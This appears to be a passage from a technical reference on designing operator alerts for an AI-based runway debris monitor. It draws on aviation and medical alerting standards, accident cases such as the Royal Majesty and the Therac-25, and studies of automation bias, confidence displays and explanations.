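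An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target for the average alarm rate is based on the time an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond, which the IChemE Safety Centre puts at about ten minutes. The equipment supplier Emerson sets a similar target of fewer than 288 alarms a day, or two every ten minutes, and recommends action above 432 a day. Some of the IChemE figures, including the average alarm rate, draw on the third edition of EEMUA 191, so a designer should check them against the fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

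With the loose threshold, the runway monitor raises fewer than 4 alerts a day, far below any of these limits. The limits concern workload, so a system can meet them even when more than 90% of its alerts are false. They also apply to the combined alarms from everything on the operator's console. If the runway lights, weather sensors and radio equipment together already produce an alarm every ten minutes, a new source can add few more without exceeding the limits.

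Averages can also hide the worst hours. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators need alarms most when a plant is unstable, which is also when most alarm systems fail. It adds that facilities other than large process plants should adjust the figures to their own conditions.

Heavy rain could cause a similar problem at the runway. Suppose the system makes 30 checks in a busy hour and rain pushes every picture over the threshold. The operator would receive an alert every two minutes, or five in ten minutes, which is well into the poor range for an average alert rate. Raising the threshold would reduce the alerts but also hide real errors when they may be most frequent. The designer could instead have the monitor detect the pattern after the first few alerts and replace them with a single alert stating that the camera reports are unreliable and drivers have to inspect the runway until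 the rain stops.

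## What the alert should say and how it should be given

That single alert about the rain still has to reach the operator and lead to the right action. Its designer has to decide how urgent it is, which senses it uses, where it appears, what it says, how long it lasts, what happens when the operator acknowledges it, and when to delay it.

Aviation has rules for most of these choices. The fullest guidance is *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), in which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how manufacturers of large aeroplanes can comply with section 25.1322, its rule on alerts. The European counterpart, CS 25.1322, is harmonised with the US rule. Neither rule applies to equipment beside a runway, but designers of such equipment can borrow from both. The FAA bases its guidance on experience of certifying aeroplanes and seldom reports how the alternatives compared in experiments.

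### Urgency

Alerts on a flight deck have three levels.

| Level | What the crew has to do | Colour | Senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Know at once, and decide or act at once | Red | At least two |
| Caution | Know at once, and respond less urgently | Amber or yellow | At least two |
| Advisory | Know, and perhaps respond later | Any except red or green | Usually one |

Green is unsuitable for an advisory because it usually means that everything is normal. A condition the crew does not need to know about should not cause an alert. In the FAA's example, a failed sensor may not need an alert if the system has several others, but it does if it was the only one.

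Some warnings are so urgent that the crew has no time to find out what set off a general light or tone. The FAA calls these warnings time-critical and gives ground proximity as an example. Each needs its own voice message or tone and its own visual signal directly in front of each pilot.

The right alert level for the invented runway system depends on the traffic. When the monitor flags a "clear" report as possibly wrong, the operator needs a warning if an aircraft is about to enter the runway. If the next movement is 20 minutes away, a caution is enough, since there is time to send a driver. A flagged "debris" report may need only an advisory, because the runway is already closed. The FAA similarly accepts that an alert's priority may change with the phase of flight.

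The urgency of an alert is separate from the likelihood of an error. An "error possible" alert while an aircraft is lining up may need a faster response than an "error likely" alert in the middle of the night. A designer who uses red for "likely" and amber for "possible" cannot also use those colours to show how quickly the operator must act.

Alarms on medical equipment follow IEC 60601-1-8, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It ranks them as high, medium or low priority according to how badly the patient could be hurt if nobody responds, and how soon. For example, an alarm for a reversible injury is high priority if the injury could happen almost immediately, medium if there is usually time to prevent it by hand, and low if it would take longer still.

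The aviation levels are based on the response the crew has to make, and the medical levels on the harm that follows if nobody responds. The medical method may be easier to apply to the runway, because the designer has already listed the harm from each error when planning the monitor and only has to add how soon that harm could occur. The designer can then use the aviation definitions to check whether the operator can respond in the way the level implies.

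### Sight, sound, touch and speech

Warnings and cautions must engage at least two senses, so that a pilot who is looking elsewhere or listening to the radio still notices them.

Text can give details and stay on the screen as long as needed, but it works only if somebody looks at it. Pilots, for example, often overlook changes in their mode labels.

A tone reaches people wherever they are looking, but they have to remember what it means. The FAA notes that studies disagree on how many different tones a crew can use, but generally put the limit below ten. It recommends that sounds differ in more than one respect, such as pitch and rhythm, and that they avoid the frequencies that dominate the background noise. They must be audible in the worst noise the crew will encounter, but not so loud that they interfere with the response. Building the sound up over 20–30 milliseconds makes it less startling.

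Speech can identify the problem without requiring the operator to look at anything or learn another tone. The students in the gauge experiment responded quickly to a reliable spoken alert, but the researchers did not compare speech with a tone. EASA warns that people who hear several spoken messages at once may misunderstand or miss one. It suggests using voice when the user's hands are busy, and visual or tactile signals when the user is already listening to something else. The FAA advises against a voice that sounds tense or panicked, because crews from different cultures may interpret it differently.

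A tactile alert works in a noisy room and does not interrupt a conversation. The FAA accepts touch as one of the two required senses. A tactile alert suits a cockpit better than a control room, because a pilot is often holding the controls, while a control room operator would have to remember to put on something like a vibrating wristband.

A reasonable choice for the runway would be text and a short spoken message for a warning, text and a tone for a caution, and text alone for an advisory. If the operator spends much of the day on the radio, a distinctive tone may be better than speech for the warning. The airport can compare the tone and speech in a simulator, with recorded radio traffic in the background.

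### Place on the display

The FAA wants the main warning and caution lights in each pilot's primary field of view. The text that explains them should appear in one dedicated area, so the crew always knows where to look. Advisories should appear where the crew checks periodically.

It also gives minimum sizes. A main warning light should cover at least one degree of the pilot's view, which is about 12 millimetres at a distance of 70 centimetres. The FAA accepts letters whose height is 1/200 of the viewing distance, or 3.5 millimetres at the same distance. By the same ratio, an operator reading a wall display from four metres away would need letters at least 20 millimetres high.

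An operator can miss even a large alert if they aren't watching the screen. Some cockpits have a head-up display, a transparent screen through which the pilot looks out at the runway. Because the pilot's eyes are focused far away, they may not notice alerts on the instrument panel below, so the FAA wants time-critical warnings to appear on the head-up display as well. A runway operator who looks out of the window during busy periods may similarly miss alerts on a screen, and a sound can partly solve this problem.

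An alert about an AI component's error is usually best placed where the operator reads the component's answer. If the monitor flags a "clear" report as possibly wrong, the alert should replace the word "clear". If the alert appeared in a separate window, the screen would show two contradictory messages, and a busy operator might see only the familiar green "clear".

The alert also has to look different from the component's ordinary reports. An operator could mistake a red "camera report unreliable" message for a red "debris" report and send a driver to look for an object that nobody has detected. The FAA gives a similar example from the cockpit, where the design must not let pilots misread a fire warning for one engine as a fire in another. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 11* limits the use of red, amber and yellow outside alerts so that these colours keep their effect.

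An airport may already have an alarm display for lights, weather sensors and radio equipment. The FAA recommends adding new alerts to the existing system where possible. If the new monitor needs its own sound, the designer should rank it against the existing sounds, because several may go off at once.

### Wording

The text of a flight deck alert is very short. The FAA recommends three elements: a general heading such as "FUEL", the specific part or location, and the nature of the problem, such as "LOW". The message only has to lead the crew to the right checklist, which contains the rest.

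EASA asks for much more after a failure. HF-31 requires an explanation of the failure and its effects. Under HF-32, users should also receive instructions for using a backup, a manual process or another source of information. They should know when to expect normal service again and where to get help. HF-33 allows the system to carry out a proposed solution after the user confirms it.

When an AI component makes an error, the monitor may not be able to identify the cause. A designer can limit the alert to four things: what is wrong, which outputs it affects and since when, what the system is doing now, and what the operator should do.

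Suppose the cameras report "clear" at 10:05, but the radar detects an object near the north end of the runway. The two sources last agreed at 10:02. The table shows a poor alert and a good one.

| What the operator needs to know | Poor alert | Good alert |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | "CAM 2 LOW CONF (E17)" | "RUNWAY CAMERAS, NORTH END: REPORT UNRELIABLE. Radar detects an object. Cameras do not." |
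| Which outputs are affected, and since when | No information | "Do not rely on camera reports for the north end after 10:02." |
| What the system is doing now | No information. The main screen still shows "CLEAR" in green. | "'Clear' withdrawn. Runway status: UNKNOWN." |
| What to do | No information | "Hold traffic. Send a driver to the marked spot." |

The good alert reports a disagreement between the cameras and the radar, because the monitor cannot determine which is wrong. "Camera error" would be shorter, but the fault could be in the radar.

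The time matters because an operator may already have used a wrong report. If an aircraft took off at 10:03, it may have dropped the object or run over it, and the operator can warn the pilot. A monitor often cannot determine when a problem began, but it can give the last time its evidence supported the component's answer.

The good alert is still long for someone with an aircraft approaching. The designer can put "RUNWAY STATUS UNKNOWN. HOLD TRAFFIC" in large letters and the rest in smaller text below. A spoken version should contain only the large text. Causes, expected repair times and telephone numbers can go on a separate page, which satisfies EASA's longer list without delaying the first action.

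### How long the alert lasts

The FAA lets the duration of an alert sound depend on what the crew needs. If pilots need a continuous reminder while they correct the problem, the sound should repeat until the problem ends, and they should not be able to cancel it. If they only have to acknowledge the alert, the sound should repeat until they do. For a caution that needs no continuous reminder, playing the sound once is enough. Any advisory tone should also play only once.

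A repeated sound is hard to miss, but it can make thinking or talking harder. The FAA therefore does not want spoken alerts to repeat if this would interfere with the crew's response. Text is less intrusive and can remain until the condition ends. If the crew can clear a message earlier, they should be able to tell that the system has stored it and to recall it.

### The Royal Majesty

The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* shows what can happen when an alert is too brief and too small. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 and ran aground near Nantucket the next evening, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board were hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes in detail how the ship's equipment reported the problem.

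About an hour after departure, the satellite navigation receiver's antenna cable came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. The receiver kept sending positions to the autopilot, and over the next 33 hours the ship drifted steadily west of its planned route.

The receiver had detected the loss of satellite data and signalled it in four ways.

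| What the receiver did | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| It chirped like a wristwatch alarm for about a second. | It was in the chart room, where the officers at the console were unlikely to hear it. |
| It continuously showed the letters "SOL" and "DR", meaning that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. | The letters were very small, and none of the officers noticed them. |
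| It changed a code in its data from "valid" to "invalid". | The autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to check the code. |
| It closed a switch that could turn on an external alarm. | The installer had not connected an alarm to the switch. |

The receiver's location explains only part of this. The NTSB's earlier letter, *Safety Recommendation* (1995), reports that the receiver was behind a wall, about 15 feet behind the navigation console. By the FAA's formula, letters would have to be 0.9 inches high to be readable from 15 feet, and the display was only 3 inches high. But the officers regularly went to the receiver to copy its coordinates onto the chart. They testified that they understood "SOL" and "DR" and had seen them before. On this voyage, they apparently read the numbers without noticing the letters on the same display.

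The autopilot had a loud alarm of its own, which sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's dead-reckoning estimate. After the cable came loose, both positions came from the same speed and heading data, so they were almost identical and the alarm stayed silent. This alarm had usually sounded in earlier episodes of poor satellite reception, and the NTSB suggests that the officers had come to rely on it instead of checking the receiver. It compares this with the primary/backup inversion that Wiener and Curry described in 1980, in which people treat a backup alarm as their main source of information.

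Meanwhile, the detailed map on the radar screen showed the ship on its planned route. The NTSB considered this map one reason the officers discounted other evidence, such as lights that the lookouts reported. Besides the equipment, it blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, inadequate training by the cruise line, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course.

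The NTSB concluded that the officers would have learned of the problem soon after leaving Bermuda if the receiver's alarm had continued until somebody silenced it, or if the installer had connected the external alarm. Even the quiet internal alarm could plausibly have alerted them if it had kept sounding, because an officer soon had to visit the receiver to plot the next position. The NTSB recommended continuous alarms that the user has to silence, and a display of critical equipment status at the main console. Many Boeing 737 MAX aircraft later also flew without a working alert, in their case for disagreement between two of their sensors.

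According to the NTSB, the ship's next receiver had no dead-reckoning function and sent no position when it lost the satellites, which should immediately set off the autopilot's alarm. Withdrawing a doubtful output can therefore be more effective than labeling it. The runway display also withdraws a doubtful output when it replaces "clear" with "unknown". But the operator then loses an estimate that may still be useful, so a designer might show it elsewhere, clearly marked as unverified.

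### Acknowledgement

Operators acknowledge an alert to confirm that they have noticed it. The FAA wants crews to be able to turn off the sound or flashing light of each warning or caution by acknowledging it, unless the alert has to be continuous. The alert should then reset automatically so that it can signal the next problem.

Acknowledging an alert should not change anything else. On the *Royal Majesty*, the watch officers had discovered by trial and error that acknowledging the autopilot's position alarm could make the autopilot accept a bad satellite position. They learned to switch to another steering mode before acknowledging the alarm.

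The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, had a more dangerous version of this problem. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries. According to *Therac-25 software development and design*, the software turned off the beam when it detected a malfunction. However, the machine gave the operator poor information and an easy way to continue.

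*The Operator Interface* describes two ways the machine could stop. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", which was supposed to be less serious, the operator could press "P" to continue with the same settings, up to five times. Some error messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64.

The teaching site Computing Cases recounts one of the accidents, at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, where the machine had treated 500 patients over two years. The operator corrected a typing mistake in the treatment settings and started the beam, and the machine stopped almost at once. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", a treatment pause, and a delivered dose of only 6 of the prescribed 202 units. The operator pressed "P", and after a moment the machine stopped again with the same message.

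The patient had received a massive overdose. Leveson and Turner report that the only explanation of the code was "dose input 2", which meant that the dose was either too high or too low. The operator's manual did not explain the codes. The screen showed 6 units, so an operator had good reason to think that the dose was too low and that the treatment should continue.

Better wording would have helped, for example: "DOSE UNKNOWN. It may be too high. Beam off. Do not continue. Check the patient and call the physicist." The urgency level was also wrong. An alert that covers both an underdose and an overdose should have the urgency level of an overdose, because the operator has to rule out an overdose. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents and that only partial information exists on how the manufacturer developed and managed the software, so it is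 hard to know why this malfunction caused only a pause.

Stops were common and mostly harmless, and the "P" key spared operators a full reset each time, which would have slowed treatment considerably. But such frequent, harmless stops also taught operators to press "P" almost automatically. The FAA addresses a similar risk in its guidance on faulty alerting systems. Crews should have a way to suppress an alert caused by a fault, but they should not be able to use it by accident or out of habit.

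For the runway, one button should silence the sound and leave everything else unchanged. The screen would still show "UNKNOWN", and the runway would stay closed. To reopen it, the operator would have to take a separate step, such as entering what the driver found. This adds a few seconds to each false alert, which is acceptable with fewer than four alerts a day. With a hundred a day, operators would probably start entering the driver's findings by habit too.

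### Holding an alert back

Sometimes an alert should wait or not appear at all. The FAA calls this inhibiting an alert and recommends it when the distraction or the crew's response could cause a hazard, when the crew does not need the information, or when one higher-level alert can replace several related ones. The system can inhibit alerts automatically, or the crew can do it by hand.

An alert that people switch off by hand may stay off. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* normally set the ship's depth alarm to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. In port they set it to 0 so that it would not sound continuously. After the ship ran aground, investigators found the alarm still set to 0. The NTSB concluded that the normal setting would have alerted the second officer in time, possibly as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

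The FAA wants a "clear and unmistakable indication" that an alert has been manually inhibited, for as long as the inhibit lasts. It would be even better if the inhibit ended automatically. Suppose the runway operator switches off the debris monitor while snowploughs are working, because every plough would trigger it. The monitor should come back on when the last plough leaves, and until then the screen should not show "clear".

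When several alerts compete, the most urgent one comes first. The FAA recommends playing only one sound at a time and letting it finish, unless waiting would delay the response to something more urgent. An interrupted alert can repeat afterwards if the problem still exists. The manufacturer has to show that delaying or inhibiting alerts does not reduce safety.

The designer should consider which decisions each alert affects before letting the system delay it, because urgency alone is not always a good guide. Suppose a pilot reports an engine fire and is about to land, and the operator is busy calling the fire service. An alert about a doubtful "debris" report on the other runway can wait, but an alert that the "clear" report for the landing runway is unreliable must come through at once, because it affects the decision the operator is making.

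The single alert for heavy rain is what the FAA calls a collector message. The FAA recommends using one when the combined problem needs a different response from the individual problems, as when an aeroplane loses two hydraulic systems instead of one. After an individual camera alert, a driver goes to a marked spot. In heavy rain, every camera report is in doubt, so the driver has to inspect the whole runway before each movement. The system should hold back the individual alerts then, so that nobody follows the wrong instruction.

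### Spoken assistants

An assistant that takes spoken questions can fail to understand the speaker, perhaps because the room is noisy or stress has changed their voice. EASA wants such a system to monitor its own precision and announce when it will suspend speech (see the first part of this reference). The guidance under HF-21 sets out what should happen around that announcement.

1. Either the user or the system can decide to stop using speech. Users will mostly notice the problem when they have to repeat themselves.
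2. The system provides a proper way to end the spoken interaction.
3. It offers another means, such as a screen, keyboard or printed output.
4. It confirms to the user that this alternative is working.
5. It provides a way to return to speech when conditions allow.

EASA explicitly rejects simply muting the system in a degraded situation. The system still has to inform the user and draw attention to the information. Otherwise an operator could take silence to mean nothing is wrong. At the runway, the announcement might be: "Speech recognition unreliable. Speech will stop now. Use the keyboard. The keyboard is ready." The same words should appear on the screen, since noise that prevents the system from understanding the operator may also prevent the operator from hearing the announcement.

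The guidance is less clear about what should replace free speech. Under HF-23, the system should be able to switch to procedural language (a restricted vocabulary with fixed grammar, like that of air traffic radio) when performance degrades. But under HF-21, EASA writes that procedural language is not an alternative when noise or the speaker's altered voice causes the problem. The two passages are compatible if the right replacement depends on the cause. Fixed phrases can help when the system recognizes the words but misinterprets a loosely worded request. If it cannot recognize the words, the operator needs a keyboard or screen.

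A measure of how well the system understands speech also does not show whether its answers are right. Suppose the assistant hears a question about the runway lights perfectly and answers "at 16:00", although the notice gives 18:00. Its speech recognition is working, so this procedure would not trigger an announcement. If a separate check then finds the mistake, the assistant should correct that answer: "Correction: the runway lights return at 18:00, not 16:00." It should also show the correction in writing, because the operator may have written down the first answer or passed it on.

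## Helping operators find the errors the system does not detect

A correction like the one about the runway lights is possible only if some check finds the mistake. Otherwise the operator has to find it. With the strict threshold, the hypothetical runway monitor misses about 2.1 of the 10 errors in an average month. An operator who finds half of these by other means leaves about 1 undiscovered, while one who has stopped looking and finds only a tenth leaves about 1.9.

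A looser threshold would catch some of the missed errors, but hardly any of those the component makes with high confidence on ordinary images. The operator may have the last chance to catch these before an aircraft enters the runway.

### What the operator needs

To catch a wrong "clear", the operator needs evidence that does not come from the AI component, the time and a reason to look at that evidence, and the skill to judge it.

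The word "clear" on a screen is not evidence in this sense. The camera picture is better because a person may recognise a tyre where the component found a shadow, but the person and the component still depend on the same lens and the same light. A look out of the window or a driver's report depends on neither. Marks that the component adds to the picture can make it less useful. If the component draws boxes around the objects it has found, the missed tyre has no box, and the operator may look at the boxes instead. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research showing a similar problem in radiology, where incorrect computer prompts made readers miss cancers that they had read correctly unaided.

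Because the errors are so rare, the operator cannot spend 20 seconds on each of the month's 10,000 pictures and has to choose which to study. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 of the checks take place on wet asphalt and contain 1.4 of the 2.1 missed errors. An operator who studies only those pictures and recognises three quarters of the errors in them finds about half of all the missed errors in less than six hours. If the developers know from their tests which conditions the missed errors cluster in, they can make the screen bring up the picture in those conditions.

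A hurried check may also be less effective. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it seems to have made it more severe, as participants' answers moved closer to the wrong AI output.

People look harder when they expect to find something. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were told before a classification task that the AI could make errors later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of those who were not warned. The two groups' estimates of the error rate did not differ significantly, so the warning may have changed what people reported more than what they saw. A specific warning, such as "wet asphalt: check dark strips", would probably be more useful than a general one because it also tells the operator where to look.

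### What happens when the AI is wrong

Much of the evidence on skill comes from medicine, where researchers can deliberately show people a wrong diagnosis and count how many accept it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

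The two groups had scored almost the same until the suggestions were wrong, so their ordinary results would not have shown which group could catch an error. An airport that assesses its operators only when the AI component works well would not find out which of them can catch its errors either.

The gap between beginners and professionals was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. Wrong AI feedback on X-ray images reduced students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to be more confident with the AI than without it, but their confidence was not related to the AI's accuracy.

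These comparisons do not show how people would have done on the same cases without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) measured this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe, and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI. The other six included predictions from a model, and in half of those at least one prediction was probably wrong.

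One group saw every prediction. For the other, the system withheld suspect predictions and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". This is the medical equivalent of replacing "clear" with "unknown". The table covers only decisions where the prediction was suspect.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
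| Treatment given when the patient did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment omitted when the patient needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Each decision was a yes or a no, so an accuracy of 50% means that clinicians rejected roughly half of the wrong predictions.

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about the level without AI, but omissions stayed as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. Clinicians had to tick a box confirming that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative, but Jabbour and colleagues suggest that they may still have read it as the absence of a disease, or that the displayed predictions came to mind more easily than the missing one. The 78 participants who had used decision support before did about as well with withheld predictions as with no AI. That comparison was exploratory, and those participants also tended to be older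 and were more often physicians.

The runway display could cause the same mistake. If four sections of the runway read "clear" and the fifth is blank, an operator may take the blank to mean that nothing is there. "UNKNOWN. HOLD TRAFFIC" is safer because it includes an instruction, though the designer should test that wording too.

The AI's output was wrong for nearly a third of the later mammograms in the mammogram study and for half of the AI-assisted patient cases in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. A runway operator encounters wrong output once in 1,000 checks and has much less reason to expect it, so control room operators may catch a smaller share of errors than the people in these experiments did. On the other hand, a strip of tyre may be easier to recognise than pneumonia.

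### Raw data beside the output

The most direct way to provide evidence is to show the camera picture and the radar return next to the component's report. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what a person can find this way. In the study, one scientist in a physics laboratory directed a team of AI agents that ran X-ray measurements of tiny, regularly packed particles. A lead agent divided the work among specialised agents, which controlled the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and drew live plots.

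The researchers kept every message from three sessions, and an AI pipeline later traced who had introduced each error and who first caught it. A human annotator checked a sample of 21 corrections and agreed with the pipeline on 18.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections in the record | 87 | 162 | 143 |
| Errors introduced by AI agents | 77 | 137 | 121 |
| Of these, caught by the scientist | 15 (19%) | 12 (9%) | 26 (21%) |
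| Of these, caught by AI agents | 62 (81%) | 125 (91%) | 95 (79%) |
| Errors introduced by the scientist | 5 | 9 | 7 |

(The record does not show who introduced the remaining 36.)

Across the three sessions, the scientist caught 53 of the 335 errors that came from the agents, or about 16%. The record contains only errors that somebody caught, so this share is not a detection rate. Many of the errors were trivial, and about a third or more of the corrections involved only correcting a statement. The results come from one scientist at one instrument.

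In one example, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 millimetres apart. The lead agent checked the setting and confirmed it. The scientist then saw from a plot that the measured positions all lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres, because the setting had never taken effect. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong one of two structures, and that the analysis had fitted directions to data with no valid peak.

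The agents often diagnosed problems through code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense. But the scientist depended on plots that another AI agent had drawn. If that agent had plotted the intended positions instead of the measured ones, the plots would not have shown the grid error. At the runway, the picture should therefore go from the camera to the screen without passing through the AI component, and carry its own time stamp so the operator can see whether it is current.

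### Displays of the present goal and the next action

When a system acts by itself, the operator also needs to know what it is about to do. The captain of the MD-88 had to infer from small labels whether the aircraft would level off at 5,000 feet. About 20 seconds before the aircraft passed that altitude, a line reading "Climbing. Will not stop at 5,000" would have contradicted his expectation that it would level off.

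If the runway system opens and closes the runway automatically, its display might read: "Next: reopen runway at 10:12. Reason: cameras report clear. Driver has not reported." An operator who has just heard over the radio that the driver is still on the runway can stop the system before it acts, because the operator has information that the system lacks. If the system had missed the tyre and wrongly reported "clear", the same display would read "Next: runway stays open". The operator would expect this, so the display would not help them notice the error.

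More information does not necessarily lead to better outcomes, according to two experiments described in *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025). The experiments compared three amounts of information, based on levels taken from Chen and colleagues. The smallest covered the system's state, goals and proposed actions. The next added the system's reasoning, and the largest also added how likely it was to succeed and how uncertain that estimate was. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues warn that irrelevant or excessive information can overwhelm the user.

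*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié and Kebir, 2026) presents an interface that shows the automation's state, its proposed actions and who is responsible for each task. In workshops, expert controllers helped to settle how far ahead the interface should preview actions and how selective its explanations should be. The workshops give evidence about what controllers would accept in their work, but finding out whether controllers would also catch a wrong proposal needs an experiment that includes wrong proposals.

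### Displays of confidence

A confidence display can show the operator when a closer look is worthwhile. The classic experiment is by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Their decision aid helped pilots detect and handle in-flight icing. It used a neural network, so it was a learned component in the sense used here. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half also had continually updated information about its confidence, which according to Taylor included the current level and its trend.

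The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. The aircraft's behaviour was independent evidence that the response was wrong, and the reversals suggest that seeing low confidence in the aid's advice gave pilots a reason to act on that evidence.

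A runway operator may have no such evidence, and the display helps only if confidence is low when the component is wrong. For the tyre on wet asphalt, it might read 97%. If the monitor also uses this confidence value, every error it misses has a confidence high enough to pass the threshold, so the display would reassure the operator about those same errors. To help the operator find them, the display needs to show a measure that the monitor does not use.

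A language model's stated confidence can be a weak guide to whether its answer is correct. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested people and AI models on 3,957 questions, such as whether a plan by an AI agent is unsafe. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct answer had the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time for Anthropic's Sonnet and 68% for Google's Gemini, compared with 50% for guessing. Shi and colleagues add that better calibration does not necessarily identify more errors. For example, a model that is right 65% of the time and always states a confidence of 65% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

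Confidence displays might also stop people from rejecting correct output. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and suggests explanations or live confidence scores as remedies. The display may not need to show the score all the time. Taylor cites work by Okamura and Yamada that recommends a cue only when the user's trust clearly needs correcting. For the runway, a cue that appears only when confidence is low would be another alert, and like any other it would need a threshold and a limit on false alerts.

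### Explanations

An explanation might help the operator notice that the component has reasoned badly. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short text and at least one image. A control group worked alone, while three other groups received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. The first saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, and the third saw a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis.

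Radiologists who received step-by-step arguments were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group's and 7.2 points higher than that of radiologists who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong advice give less support to that conclusion. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with the step-by-step argument and in 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75%), so some of the improvement may come from better advice. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the improvement was no longer significant.

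They reply that this restriction removes the cases in which the advice made the most difference. In a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step format still did better. The format may well improve diagnosis, but there is only weak evidence that it does so by exposing the model's errors.

The list of five diagnoses did much worse. Radiologists followed its first entry in 80% of the cases in which both that entry and its explanation were wrong. People do not necessarily use the alternatives they are shown. Shi and colleagues gave some of their raters three candidate answers in random order. On two of the task sets, when the model's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11% and 16% of the raters who picked a listed answer chose the correct one.

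Other medical studies give reasons for caution. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians, but that biased responses greatly reduced this benefit and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In the radiography study, heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the AI, tended to make users unsure of their diagnosis. This doubt could be useful if it leads them to look again, but harmful if their first answer was right.

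Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues point out that an explanation does not necessarily reflect how the system reached its answer. In an experiment they describe, participants rated the AI they found more explainable as more trustworthy, regardless of the method behind the explanation.

The safest explanation is probably one that the operator can check against something else. With "Clear: dark strip at the north end classified as shadow", the operator can look at the camera picture and judge whether the strip is a shadow, whereas "Clear: no objects found" only repeats the answer. Checking has to be easy, because people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to the same review.

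### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The designer can also withhold the component's answer until the operator has given one. For the runway, the operator would see the picture and press "clear" or "debris" before the component's report appeared. If the two answers disagreed, the runway would stay closed until somebody had inspected it.

The argument for this order is that people often cannot work effectively with a recommendation they had no part in producing, particularly when the AI is wrong (Zhang, 2025, doctoral thesis). A milder version helps people form a judgement without requiring them to state it. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares two kinds of support for pilots who may have to divert to another airport. In one, the system recommends an airport and the pilots reason backwards from that choice. In the other, the system helps them assess the surrounding airports throughout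 the flight, so they already know the options when something goes wrong.

People who make their own judgement before seeing the AI's can still defer to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, which is the intended effect, but others did so because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was greater trust in the AI.

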